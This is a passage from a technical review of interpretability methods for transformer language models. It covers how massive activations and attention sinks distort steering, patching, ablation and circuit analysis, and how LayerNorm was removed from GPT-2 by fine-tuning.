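Using the layer's average norm causes a different problem, because a single outlier token can inflate it. If 63 tokens in a 64-token passage have activations of norm 31.6 and one has an activation of norm 3,000, the average is 78. A relative dose of 0.2 then gives an edit of norm 15.6, which is about half the norm of an ordinary activation instead of a fifth. The median, or an average that excludes such tokens, avoids this.

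Massive activations can also enter the steering vector. Xenos and colleagues average each prompt's activations over all its tokens, which is a common choice. A value of 2,600 at the first token adds 52 to the average of a 50-token prompt but only 26 to that of a 100-token prompt. If the examples of a behaviour are shorter than the contrasting ones, the steering vector can have an entry of 26 that comes only from the difference in length. Adding this entry at ordinary tokens would raise the scale and shrink the rest of the content.

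Feng and colleagues multiply chosen coordinates instead of adding to them, so each change is proportional to the coordinate's current value. In one of their tests, scaling a single coordinate of a head's output raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5 to 74.5 percent. Using this method on the residual stream requires checking for massive coordinates, because a 10 percent increase adds 0.02 to an ordinary entry of 0.2 but 260 to a massive entry of 2,600.

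### Patching between runs with different scales

Activation patching copies an activation from a source run into a target run. Copying the whole residual stream at a token also copies its scale, so the next layer receives the same input at that token as in the source run. But if we copy only one component's output, normalization divides it by the target run's scale. A head output of norm 10 has norm 9.5 after normalization in a source run with the ordinary token of the running example, but only 3 in a target run where the same position has a coordinate of 100. The patch then appears to have a weak effect, although the head wrote the same vector in both runs.

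Such mismatches can occur in ordinary prompt pairs, because the positions of massive activations depend on the prompt. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B, the first full stop has them if the text has no beginning-of-sequence token. Adding that token moves them to the start. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break has them, so an extra full stop early in one prompt changes the scale at a later full stop. In LLaMA2-70B, Sun and colleagues found that the token "2" has massive activations only in some contexts, such as dates and years. Comparing the scales of both runs at the patched position reveals the mismatch and takes almost no extra computation.

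Patching part of a vector can create a scale that neither run had. Suppose the source run has a coordinate of 100 and the target run does not. Copying every coordinate except the large one makes the copied entries 3.3 times larger after normalization than they were in the source run. Copying only the large coordinate shrinks all of the target's original content to 30 percent of its normalized size. An experimenter could mistake the resulting change in output for an effect of information stored in the large coordinate.

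The same problem affects patches along a single direction u of length 1. If the stream's component along u is a in the target run and b in the source run, replacing a with b changes the squared scale by

s′² − s² = (b² − a²) / d

With a = 0, b = 30 and an ordinary token in the target run, the scale rises from 1 to 1.38, and everything else in the stream shrinks to 73 percent of its original size. Repeating the patch with the next layer's scale frozen at its value in the target run measures this side effect, as it does for ablations. The change in scale also affects gradient-based estimates of patching, and an earlier section covers the errors in those estimates.

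### Zero and mean ablation of massive coordinates

Setting massive activations to zero can severely damage a model's performance, while setting them to their average values usually does no harm. In LLaMA2-13B, Sun and colleagues found that zeroing the model's two massive activations cut average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests from 71.9 to 37.5 percent. Replacing them with their averages left accuracy at 71.9 percent, and zeroing the same number of median-sized activations had no effect. Owen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of their models.

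| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |

A model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a perplexity in the millions means that the model has become confidently wrong. Owen and colleagues noticed that zeroing massive activations tends to do the most damage where they appear and disappear abruptly, as in LLaMA2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, they grow in several steps, and zeroing them is nearly harmless. Gemma-7B is an exception, so this pattern does not reliably predict the damage.

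Zeroing these coordinates removes the constant that the model stores there and also lowers the normalization scale. At the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the ordinary entries normally reach the next layer at about 0.004. After zeroing, they arrive at about 1, more than 200 times larger. The next layer then receives a token that no longer resembles a sink and that carries content normalization had suppressed. A collapse after zeroing therefore doesn't show what information the coordinate held. Zeroing the coordinate while keeping the original scale would separate the two changes.

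Replacing the values with their averages keeps the scale nearly intact because they vary little. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest average 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. The average must keep the sign and match the kind of token. Owen and colleagues computed separate averages for the first token and for all later positions, because the values differ greatly in size between the two. Even if the replacement does no harm, the model may still depend on the coordinates as constants.

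### What to report

Readers can judge or repeat an edit only if they know how it compares with the activation it changed. A report on a steering or patching experiment should state:

- the layer, the token positions, whether the text began with a beginning-of-sequence token, and whether the edit came before or after normalization
- the norm of the edit as actually added, and its ratio to the median norm of the stream at that layer
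- the average cosine between the edit and the activation
- the next layer's normalization scale before and after the edit, with tokens that carry massive activations listed separately
- whether the experimenter rescaled the edited activation, and to what length
- for a patch, the scales of both runs at the patched position, the coordinates copied, and the result with the scale frozen
- for an ablation, whether the replacement value was zero or an average, and which tokens and texts the average came from
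- for steering, the loss on ordinary text at the chosen strength and the effect of random directions of the same norm

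## Handling the first token in a circuit analysis

Before running anything, the analyst has to decide whether each text will begin with the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, because this determines which token becomes the attention sink. The analyst then has to decide which tokens to leave out of averages and training data, and how to interpret attention patterns in which most heads attend mainly to the first token.

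### Prepending the BOS token

If a model's training texts began with a BOS token, its prompts should too. Leaving the token out does not remove the sink, because other tokens can become the sink when they come first (Guo, Pai et al., 2024, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*).

If a prompt begins "John and Emma were working at the office" and has no BOS token, "John" becomes the attention sink, and later heads receive almost the same vector from it as they would from any other first word. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the model is bad at tracking names.

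A BOS token at position 0 attends only to itself, so it carries no information about the input, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) note in *BOS Summary*. Its vector at each layer is the same in every prompt. Copying its activation from one prompt to another therefore changes nothing, and neither does replacing it with its average over many prompts. A patching search over positions will never flag the first token, even if most heads attend to it. The same is true without a BOS token if both prompts begin with the same word.

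Some tokenizers add the BOS token automatically, so an analyst who also adds it by hand gets two. If a batch is padded on the left, position 0 of each shorter prompt holds padding instead of the BOS token. An analyst can catch both problems by printing the tokens of a few prompts.

### Leaving tokens out of averages, probes and dictionaries

An analysis can keep the BOS token in the input but exclude it from the statistics. De Varda and colleagues, for example, left the first token and any final punctuation or special token out of their sentence averages, because in most of their models these tokens had norms orders of magnitude larger than the others.

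In LLaMA2-7B, the first token has a norm of about 3,000, while an ordinary token with 4,096 entries of magnitude 0.2 has a norm of 12.8. In the average of a 15-token sentence, the first token contributes a vector of norm 200, and the other 14 contribute at most 12 in total. The averages of two sentences with unrelated content would then have a cosine similarity above 0.99.

The rule of de Varda and colleagues suits single sentences, where the only full stop comes at the end. In longer texts it would miss a sink in the middle, such as the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. Excluding all punctuation would remove too much, because most punctuation marks are ordinary tokens. It is better to measure the norms and exclude, for example, every token whose norm exceeds ten times the median for the passage. Using the same exclusions in all layers keeps the layers comparable.

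Attention can be used as the criterion instead. Su and colleagues describe a rule that adds up the attention each token receives and flags tokens whose total exceeds τ times the average, with τ set to 1,000 in one earlier study. The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the average total is 1 and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With τ = 1,000, the rule can't flag anything in a passage of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

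A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The BOS token adds only noise to its training data, because the token's vector is the same whatever the label.

The problem is worse for sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into a small number of learned features. They are trained to minimize the squared distance between each activation and its reconstruction. In a 1,000-token text with the norms above, the first token accounts for 98 percent of the total squared norm. An error of 1 percent of that token's norm adds about 900 to the loss, while failing to reconstruct an ordinary token at all adds about 164. Removing position 0 from the training data avoids this, and rescaling every activation to the same norm reduces it. If the training data excluded position 0, the analyst should also ignore any features that activate there.

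### Weighting attention by the size of the value vector

A large attention weight on a tiny value vector adds little to a head's output. Value-weighted attention corrects for this by replacing A(i, j), the attention that token i gives to token j, with

A(i, j) · ‖O v_j‖

where v_j is the value vector of token j and O is the head's output matrix. Including O matters because O v_j is what reaches the residual stream, and Guo and colleagues define their "value states" this way for that reason.

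*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports value-vector norms from π0.5, a model that controls robots. In layer 1, the BOS token's value vector has a norm of 0.73, while the median is 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. Suppose a head gives 70 percent of its attention to the BOS token and 30 percent to an image token with the median norm. Multiplying each norm by its attention weight gives 0.7 · 0.73 ≈ 0.5 for the BOS token and 0.3 · 12.5 = 3.75 for the image token. The head looks mostly idle from its attention pattern alone, but the image token accounts for about 88 percent of the sum of the weighted norms.

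Zheng and colleagues measured 78 percent of attention in that layer going to the BOS token, 11.2 percent to language tokens and 1.2 percent to image tokens. Multiplying these shares by the value norms gives about 0.57, 0.69 and 0.15, so the BOS token still supplies roughly 40 percent of the weighted total for these three groups. Norms also vary by layer. In layer 0, the BOS token's value norm is 10.64, about half the image median, so an analyst has to measure norms in every layer instead of assuming that a sink's value is small.

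Models that process images and text provide similar evidence. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that at the layer where image sinks are strongest, they receive 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but contribute only 3 to 16 percent of the norm of the attention output.

Another common fix is to delete the first token's column and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This hides how active the head is. A head that gives 98 percent of its attention to the first token, 1.5 percent to one word and 0.5 percent to another then looks the same as a head that gives those two words 75 and 25 percent.

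The same distinction applies to interventions. Zheng and colleagues compare zeroing a token's value, which leaves all attention weights unchanged, with masking the token, which redistributes its attention to the other tokens. In the example above, masking the BOS token raises the image token's contribution from 3.75 to 12.5. Masking a sink removes its contribution and also scales up the contributions of the other tokens the head attends to.

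### Heads that idle on the first token

Guo and colleagues call a head active at a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds little. A dormant head puts most of its attention on the first token. The same head can be active at some tokens in a text and dormant at others.

"Active-Dormant Attention Heads" (Guo et al., 2024) shows that a head can attend mostly to the first token when it is dormant, meaning it contributes little to the output. The paper demonstrates this in a one-layer model with one head, trained on artificial sequences of characters. After most characters, the next one depended only on the current character. After any of three trigger characters, the next one was a copy of the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. Removing the head ruined the copying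 and left the other predictions unaffected, while removing the feed-forward layer did nearly the opposite. In LLaMA2-7B, head 25 in layer 16 is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text.

Induction heads in GPT-2 Small can also give most of their attention to the first token. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator* (Li, 2026) reports that on 128-token passages beginning with a BOS token, heads 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1 (layer, then head) gave 79 to 97 percent of their attention to that token. On random tokens followed by an exact repeat, induction heads attended to the first token during the first copy. During the second copy, they gave 84 to 93 percent of their attention to the token that had followed the current token in the first copy. Heads that attend to the previous token were already active on ordinary text and did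 not change in this way.

A list of the heads in a circuit is therefore valid only for the kind of text on which the analyst found it. Someone who studied the three GPT-2 heads on ordinary prose would probably discard them. The result of mean ablation also depends on the text used to compute the mean. Over general text, where a head is mostly dormant, its average output is close to its off state, so ablation switches the head off. Over prompts that all activate the head, the average keeps whatever the outputs have in common, so ablation removes only what varies between prompts. The head can then look unimportant even if the task depends on it.

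One estimate of a head's activity at token t is 1 minus the attention that t gives to the first token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) uses this estimate but warns that punctuation can act as a local sink. If a head gives 79 percent of its attention to the first token and 15 percent to a full stop that also acts as a sink, its activity is 0.06 instead of the estimated 0.21. The estimate is good for finding candidates, but it can't replace ablation. Li found that none of the statistics computed from a head's attention matrix predicted how much the model depends on the head.

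### Indirect object identification in GPT-2

Published circuits do not always specify these choices. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 for the circuit that identifies indirect objects. They ranked heads by activation patching, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the output of the others with zero or an average. Their circuit is the smallest set of heads that preserves 90 percent of the logit difference between the right and the wrong name.

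The paper's description of the task doesn't say whether a BOS token preceded the prompts. This matters less for the templates it lists, because each starts with a word like "Then", "When" or "After", so the attention sink never falls on a name. The omission would be serious if the templates began with a name.

The choice of replacement for the remaining heads' outputs matters more. Draye and colleagues tried both zeros and averages for each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. For a dormant head, the average is close to its real output, while zero removes the small constant it reads from the first token. If many heads supply such constants, zeroing them all at once could change the model's output, and the search might have to keep some dormant heads to restore it. Reporting the results for both replacements would show whether this happens.

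### What attribution graphs omit

Because attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, they can't show why a head stopped attending to the first token. Suppose a head gives 95 percent of its attention to the first token and 5 percent to a relevant word. In a second prompt, an added feature raises the word's share to 90 percent, so every contribution the head carries from the word becomes 18 times larger. The graph for the second prompt shows the stronger connection, but it has no arrow through this head from the feature that caused the shift.

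Draye and colleagues recover part of this with an additional analysis, which they illustrate on the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". First they identify the heads that carry the connection from "large" to the predicted word "small" by blocking the paths through one head at a time and measuring how much the connection weakens. Then they trace which features influence these heads' queries and keys. The queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens at the last position, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large". In the ordinary GPT-2, more than 40 heads were needed to account for 80 percent of the connection, which makes the second step laborious.

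### Whether sinks carry information

Several papers from 2026 dispute that sinks contribute little to a head's output.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sink value vectors tend to point in the opposite direction to those of content tokens, so a sink suppresses what the head reads elsewhere. Suppose the content tokens' average value vector has a norm of 4 and the sink's has a norm of 1 and points the opposite way. If the head gives the sink 80 percent of its attention, the contributions cancel, because 0.2 · 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 · 1 = 0.8. With 100 percent on the sink, the output has a norm of 1. This fits the paper's finding that the output is smallest when the sink receives well under 100 percent of the attention. Value-weighted attention would give both sides equal weight and would not show the cancellation, so the norm of the head's whole output is worth checking too.

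*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed the dominant dimensions of the sink's keys in two models that process sound and video. Attention to the sink fell, and so did performance on two benchmarks. This shows that the models use the sink, but not that the sink carries information, because performance would also fall if the heads needed it only as an off state.

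Zheng and colleagues ran a better test because they compared zeroing the BOS token's value with swapping in the value from a different scene. Swapping changed the robot's planned actions by a median of 0.003 (root mean square, in normalized units), and zeroing changed them by 0.238. The model therefore responds to the constant part of the value but hardly to how the value varies between scenes. Zeroing also raised the number of successful attempts from 107 to 140 out of 250, and a second comparison showed a smaller gain of 6 percentage points. The result comes from one version of one model, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that it generalizes.

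In a language model with a causal mask and a BOS token, the swap test has a known answer, because the BOS token's vector is the same in every text. The vector can supply a constant, and its share of attention can vary with the text, but it carries no information about the text. Zhu and colleagues changed this by letting the BOS token attend to the whole prompt at one layer. In four image-and-text models, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over step-by-step prompting, which is about the size of the reported standard deviations. The sink also became weaker. Later layers can evidently use information about the text stored at the first token, although normally none is stored there.

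Sinks at later positions can collect information from earlier tokens, but the evidence is mixed on whether models rely on these sinks. Removing the image sinks shifted accuracy by at most three points in four of the models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, but changed the output much more in Gemma-4. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trained small models that developed both kinds of sink. The sink's value norm shrank towards zero when a head only had to switch off, but stayed as large as that of content tokens when the task required passing information from one token to all the others. A large value norm at a sink is therefore a reason to run the swap test before treating the heads that attend to it as idle.

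### Sinks under sparse attention

If heads attend to the first token because they have to attend to something, removing that requirement should weaken the sink. Draye and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a gate on every connection between two tokens. With q_i as the query of token i and k_j as the key of token j, the gate is open with probability

σ(q_i · k_j)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each softmax weight by its gate (0 or 1) and does not rescale the rest, so a head's weights can add up to less than 1, or to 0. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss near a target, here 3.50 compared with 3.48 for the original model.

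The resulting model uses 0.22 percent of its connections, which is far less than one per token in each head, so in most heads most tokens attend to nothing. In the original GPT-2, the share of attention on the BOS token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the sparse model, it is substantial only in the first three layers and close to zero from layer 5 on. This is expected if attention to the BOS token serves as an "off" state, because a closed gate serves the same purpose. The penalty on open gates also contributes, since it is as large for a gate to the BOS token as for one to a useful word.

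The sparse models also had smaller circuits. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads explained 90 percent of the sparse model's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. Across tasks, the sparse models, including a 7-billion-parameter OLMo, needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads.

A circuit found in the sparse model may differ from the original model's circuit. On indirect object identification and the greater-than task, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. Individual connections overlapped by 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. To explain the original model, researchers have to test the circuit in that model, with its attention sinks in place.

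## Removing normalization from a trained model by fine-tuning

An analyst who wants exact attributions can study a model whose normalization scales don't depend on the input. Heimersheim made such an LN-free model from GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues later did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2. They made every normalization layer linear by fixing its scale at the average value, and fine-tuned the model until it worked with the fixed scales. The LN-free models predict ordinary web text almost as well as the originals, but they can fail completely on text unlike their fine-tuning data, and they treat the first token differently.

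### The procedure

The replacement for a LayerNorm layer keeps the mean subtraction, gains and offsets:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ̄ + β

Here σ̄ is the average of σ over all tokens in a batch, and every token gets the same σ̄. Replacing all layers at once wrecks the model, so Baroni and colleagues work through them in order:

1. Fine-tune the unmodified model for 20 to 50 steps. They used OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.
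2. Treat the normalization before each attention layer as two layers, one for the queries and keys and one for the values.
3. Replace the normalization before each feed-forward layer, from the first block to the last, with a few steps of fine-tuning after each replacement. Set σ̄ to the current average at the moment of replacement, because the average drifts during fine-tuning, and keep it fixed from then on.
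4. Do the same for the query-key paths, and then for the value paths.
5. Replace the final normalization, just before the unembedding.
6. Continue fine-tuning until the loss settles, and fold the fixed maps into the weights.

GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, so the procedure takes 3 × 12 + 1 = 37 removals. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks and needs 145. The table lists the fine-tuning steps at which the removals happen.

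| Model | Removals | Feed-forward | Queries and keys | Values | Final layer | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 37 | 20–42 | 44–66 | 68–101 | 104 | 300 |
| Medium | 73 | 20–66 | 68–114 | 116–185 | 188 | 500 |
| Large | 109 | 30–170 | 174–314 | 318–528 | 534 | 600 |
| XL | 145 | 50–238 | 242–430 | 434–716 | 722 | 800 |

Heimersheim removed normalization from the query-key path before the value path because the value path was more sensitive to a fixed scale, and this order made fine-tuning more stable.

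The first token is the hardest to fit with a single constant. In GPT-2, its vector is nearly ten times as long as those of other tokens, so with a constant divisor it reaches the next layer at nearly ten times its usual size. Heimersheim gave the first token and the end-of-text tokens a separate, larger constant and removed these special cases at the end of the procedure. Baroni and colleagues instead train the model to even out the scales, by adding an auxiliary loss:

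auxiliary loss = λ · average over all tokens of (σ_token − σ̂)²

The target σ̂ is the average scale of all tokens except the first one and the end-of-text tokens. The scales are measured only at the input of the final normalization, because every token's stream passes through it. Suppose four tokens have scales of 80, 9, 10 and 11, in that order. The target is 10, the squared differences are 4,900, 1, 0 and 1, and with λ = 0.1 the auxiliary loss is about 123. Almost all of this loss comes from the first token, so training mainly shortens that token's vector. If the target included the first token, it would be 27.5, and the loss would also push up the scales of the other tokens.

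### The cost in loss

Fine-tuning on web text improves a model's predictions of web text even if normalization stays in place. The right baseline for the model without normalization is therefore a control that Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned for the same number of steps with normalization intact. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText passages held out from fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | LN-free | LN-free minus control |
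|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

At every size, the LN-free model is slightly worse than its control. It beats the original model because of the fine-tuning.

Heimersheim estimated from published scaling laws that one would expect a gap of 0.05 between models with 93 million and 117 million parameters trained on the same computing budget. He would not expect a company to accept that gap in a product. He also tested GPT-2 Small on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. The LN-free model scored 29.5 percent and the fine-tuned control 30.0 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so GPT-2 Small is too weak for this test to reveal much about normalization.

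Baroni and colleagues found that the loss gap stayed about constant with longer fine-tuning, and concluded that normalization gives a small, lasting benefit. The evidence from GPT-2 Small is less clear. Heimersheim's best model had a loss of 3.000 against 2.966 for its control, a gap of 0.034, which is half of what Baroni and colleagues report. His run took 1,200 steps and used nearly four times as much text as theirs. The two procedures differ in several ways, so the extra text may not be the reason for the smaller gap, but the size of the gap evidently depends on how one removes the layers.

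### Failures during and after removal

The LN-free GPT-2 XL has an average loss of 130 on The Pile, compared with 2.47 for its control, because of three passages out of 10,000. An earlier section described what set off these failures. In a passage of program code, the loss first exceeded 50 at a tab near the beginning and then returned to normal. Later it jumped to about 600,000 on a single token and stayed above 6,000 for several dozen tokens afterwards. The loss probably stayed high because later tokens read the oversized vectors through attention, and no normalization layer shrinks them.

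To get meaningful averages, Baroni and colleagues filtered The Pile, dropping every passage with a token found in The Pile but not in OpenWebText. The most frequent of these tokens is the tab, which they counted 4.3 million times, followed by the double line break. The filter therefore excludes a lot of ordinary source code and formatted text. On the filtered passages, the LN-free models were 0.008 to 0.065 worse than their controls, but this result holds only for text that resembles the fine-tuning data. Adding code to that data might prevent some of the failures, though other unusual inputs would always remain.

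Fine-tuning can also fail when some normalization layers are already linear and others are not, because the training loss sometimes jumps too high for the model to recover. Gradients exploded most often while normalization was being removed from the value paths, either in a single step or over several. The largest jumps in loss that the model survived came at the beginning, when normalization was removed from the feed-forward layers. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could remove normalization from the feed-forward layers or the query-key paths of all blocks at once, but the value paths always needed gaps between blocks. Heimersheim's fastest schedule removed nearly all normalization within 200 steps, and its loss never fell below 3.1. His most gradual schedule avoided large jumps but didn't produce the best model either.

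Settings that worked for the small models had to change for the large ones:

- The starting learning rate fell from 0.0006 for Small to 0.0001 for XL.
- The weight λ of the auxiliary loss fell from 0.1 to 0.01.
- The gaps between removals doubled.
- Large and XL also needed a running average over batches to estimate σ̄.

An early version of the procedure without the auxiliary loss worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models. Finding new settings took a lot of computing time, which complicates the claim that the method should scale well. XL has 12 times as many parameters as Small but needed only 2.6 times as much text, which Baroni and colleagues take as a sign that the method is feasible for larger models. However, the final run for XL took 26 GPU-hours, compared with 1.5 for Small, and neither figure includes the search for settings.

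### Fading out all layers together

Removing layers one by one is not the only way. Heimersheim had suggested blending each real scale with its constant and slowly shifting the weight to the constant. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, developed this idea using one gate g for the whole model:

output = β + g · γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + (1 − g) · c · γ̃ ⊙ (x − μ)

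At g = 1 the layer is ordinary LayerNorm, and at g = 0 it is linear. The constant c is the one that best matches the normalized vectors when the gate starts to close. The gains γ̃ start as a copy of γ and continue to train. The gate closes between steps 25 and 100 for GPT-2 Small and between steps 50 and 700 for XL. All layers change at the same time, which shows that the trouble with removing them together comes from changing them suddenly.

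The table compares the resulting models on the unfiltered Pile. The last column shows models that keep the final normalization.

| Model | Fine-tuned control | One at a time | Gate, all layers | Gate, final layer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.833 | 2.838 |
| Medium | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.625 | 2.594 |
| Large | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.654 | 2.786 |
| XL | 2.467 | 130.2 | 2.650 | 2.530 |

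The gated XL model does not have the catastrophic average loss, which is encouraging, but this result comes from one set of passages. Without the final normalization, nothing limits the size of the model's logits, so other inputs could still cause extreme losses. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to outliers and unfamiliar text as an open question. On OpenWebText, the gated models without any normalization were slightly better than the one-at-a-time models for Small and Large and slightly worse for Medium and XL. The gated Large model matched its control (2.623 against 2.624), so the persistent gap may be avoidable.

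Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final normalization is the hardest to remove. Suppose the model gives the correct token a logit of 2 and its only competitor a logit of 0. The loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits lowers it to 0.018, even though the model has learned nothing new. With a final normalization, the model can't do this by lengthening the residual stream, because the normalization divides out the length. Without it, the gradient favors a longer stream whenever the correct token is already ahead. If the correct token has probability p and leads by a margin m, the loss falls at a rate of at least (1 − p)m per unit of growth in the logarithm of the stream's length. In their small models, logits grew rapidly after they removed the final normalization. This pressure may also contribute to the overconfidence of LN-free models.

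Their remedy is an auxiliary loss with a fixed target, λ(σ_token − s)², where s is the average scale before the gate starts to close. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues has a target that moves with the batch, so it pushes token scales to be equal but does not stop them from growing together. For example, if s is 10 and the model doubles the scale of all four tokens in a batch from 10 to 20, that loss stays at zero, while the fixed-target loss rises from 0 to 100λ.

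### The first token and the attention sink

The largest internal change is in the length of the first token's vector. In GPT-2 Medium, an attention layer near the start increases this length from about 500 to 3,600, and the same happens in the fine-tuned control. In the LN-free model, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in all layers, close to that of other tokens.

The auxiliary loss encourages this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without that loss, so the constant divisor seems to be enough. Unlike real normalization, a constant divisor does not shrink a long vector in proportion to its length, so a model that kept the long vector would send a huge input to every layer. The change also fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that a long first-token vector protects earlier layers from large gradients. That protection comes from dividing by the token's own scale,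 so with a constant divisor a long vector protects nothing, and nothing in training favors keeping it.

The attention sink mostly survived. The sink rate fell from 55.3 percent of heads (confidence interval 53.1 to 58.1) to 45.3 percent (42.0 to 48.5), a real drop but a small one compared with the change in vector length. This is another case of sinks without massive activations. Heads can evidently single out the first token without an extreme vector, and in GPT-2 the position vectors keep that token distinct.

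In the LN-free copy, the first token no longer dominates averages or the training loss of a sparse autoencoder. But many heads still attend to it when they are inactive, so raw attention patterns remain as misleading as before.

### The LN-free copy as a stand-in

Researchers could study an LN-free model to learn about the original GPT-2, or as a language model in its own right. Heimersheim mainly intended the second use. He argued that fully understanding the mechanisms of any capable language model would be a major success, and proposed the LN-free model as a replacement for GPT-2 Small in interpretability research. He did not know whether findings would transfer to the original model, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution because the two models' internals are similar but not identical.

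Some of the structure remains in the LN-free model, including the confidence neurons' long output vectors and the null space they write to. Activation patching on the indirect-object task gives very similar layer-by-layer results in the original, control and LN-free models.

The fine-tuned copy loses whatever depended on the normalization scale, such as the effect of the confidence neurons and part of the self-repair. If a circuit in the original uses such a mechanism, the copy's circuit will lack it or may use a substitute built during fine-tuning. An analyst who looks only at the copy can't tell whether its circuit matches the original's. Fine-tuning can change a circuit considerably, as it did in the sparse GPT-2 of Draye and colleagues, although their intervention was more drastic than removing normalization.

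Baroni and colleagues do not test whether a circuit found in the LN-free model also holds in the original. A simple test would be to find the circuit in the LN-free copy, where attributions are exact, and then ablate the same components in the original with its normalization intact. The fine-tuned control should go through the same test, because fine-tuning alone changes some things, such as weakening the confidence neurons. If a finding holds in the copy and the control but not in the original, the difference is due to fine-tuning. If it holds only in the copy, the difference is due to removing normalization.

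*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) avoids the transfer problem by making claims only about the altered model. Somani trained a model of GPT-2 Small's size whose attention uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention. He then removed its 25 normalization layers during 5,000 further training steps, and the loss rose from 3.197 to 3.206. He compared the result with the starting model, not with a control trained for the same extra steps, so removing normalization may increase the loss by somewhat more than this.

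A linear final layer allows exact guarantees. Suppose an error of at most ε affects every coordinate of the final stream. The model still prefers token y over token t, whatever the error, if and only if

(logit of y) − (logit of t) > ε · (sum of the absolute differences between their unembedding vectors)

Somani used this to prove, for a circuit that picks the right closing quotation mark on 1,280 listed prompts, that no error up to 0.01 per coordinate changes the choice. With a real final normalization, the error would also change the scale, so the condition would be more complicated. The proof applies only to those prompts and to the altered model, in which he had also replaced the attention pattern of the circuit's one head with a small program.

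The folded model's outputs at first seemed to differ from the unfolded model's because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. Folding the weights in 64-bit precision and comparing the outputs in 32-bit reduced the largest logit difference to at most 0.00007.

### Whether the result extends beyond GPT-2

The experiments show that a model of this size can learn to do without LayerNorm's variable scales, with a small increase in loss and a larger decline in calibration and robustness. BERT learned to do without its outlier dimensions in much the same way. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The original GPT-2 does use its scales, since it breaks down if they become constants.

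Nobody seems to have published a successful removal of normalization from a trained Llama, Qwen or Gemma model. The normalization in these models is not itself the obstacle. Most open-weight language models since 2023 use RMSNorm (*Bug or Feature²*, 2026), and apart from the foldable parts, RMSNorm performs the same division as LayerNorm. Kanavalau and colleagues gradually removed RMSNorm from small models with gated feed-forward layers, though they did so while training the models from scratch (discussed in a later section).

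Massive activations are a more serious obstacle. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token has a scale of about 47 and an ordinary token one of about 0.2, so the average scale over a passage of 1,024 tokens is about 0.25. If this average became the constant divisor, the first token would arrive at about 190 times its normal size, whereas in GPT-2 it arrives at less than ten times. The feed-forward layers in LLaMA2-7B multiply two projections of their input, so their output at that token could grow by a factor of more than 30,000. The constant c of Kanavalau and colleagues gives more weight to long vectors, so the first token alone would lower it until ordinary tokens arrived at about 2 percent of their normal size. Slow removal and an auxiliary loss might let the model shorten its first token in time, as GPT-2 did, but it would have to change far more. Models such as Phi-4, whose performance hardly drops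 when their massive activations are set to zero, would be a sensible place to start.

*LENS* (2026) describes an experiment outside GPT-2 that replaced both LayerNorm and softmax in the published 14-million-parameter Pythia model with a different learned operation. After two more passes through 624,000 training samples, the model had lost much of its language ability. Because the experiment also changed softmax and did not use the gradual procedure, it is weak evidence about removing normalization alone. It suggests that a short round of retraining doesn't repair every such replacement, even in a tiny model.

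## Training models that do not develop outlier dimensions

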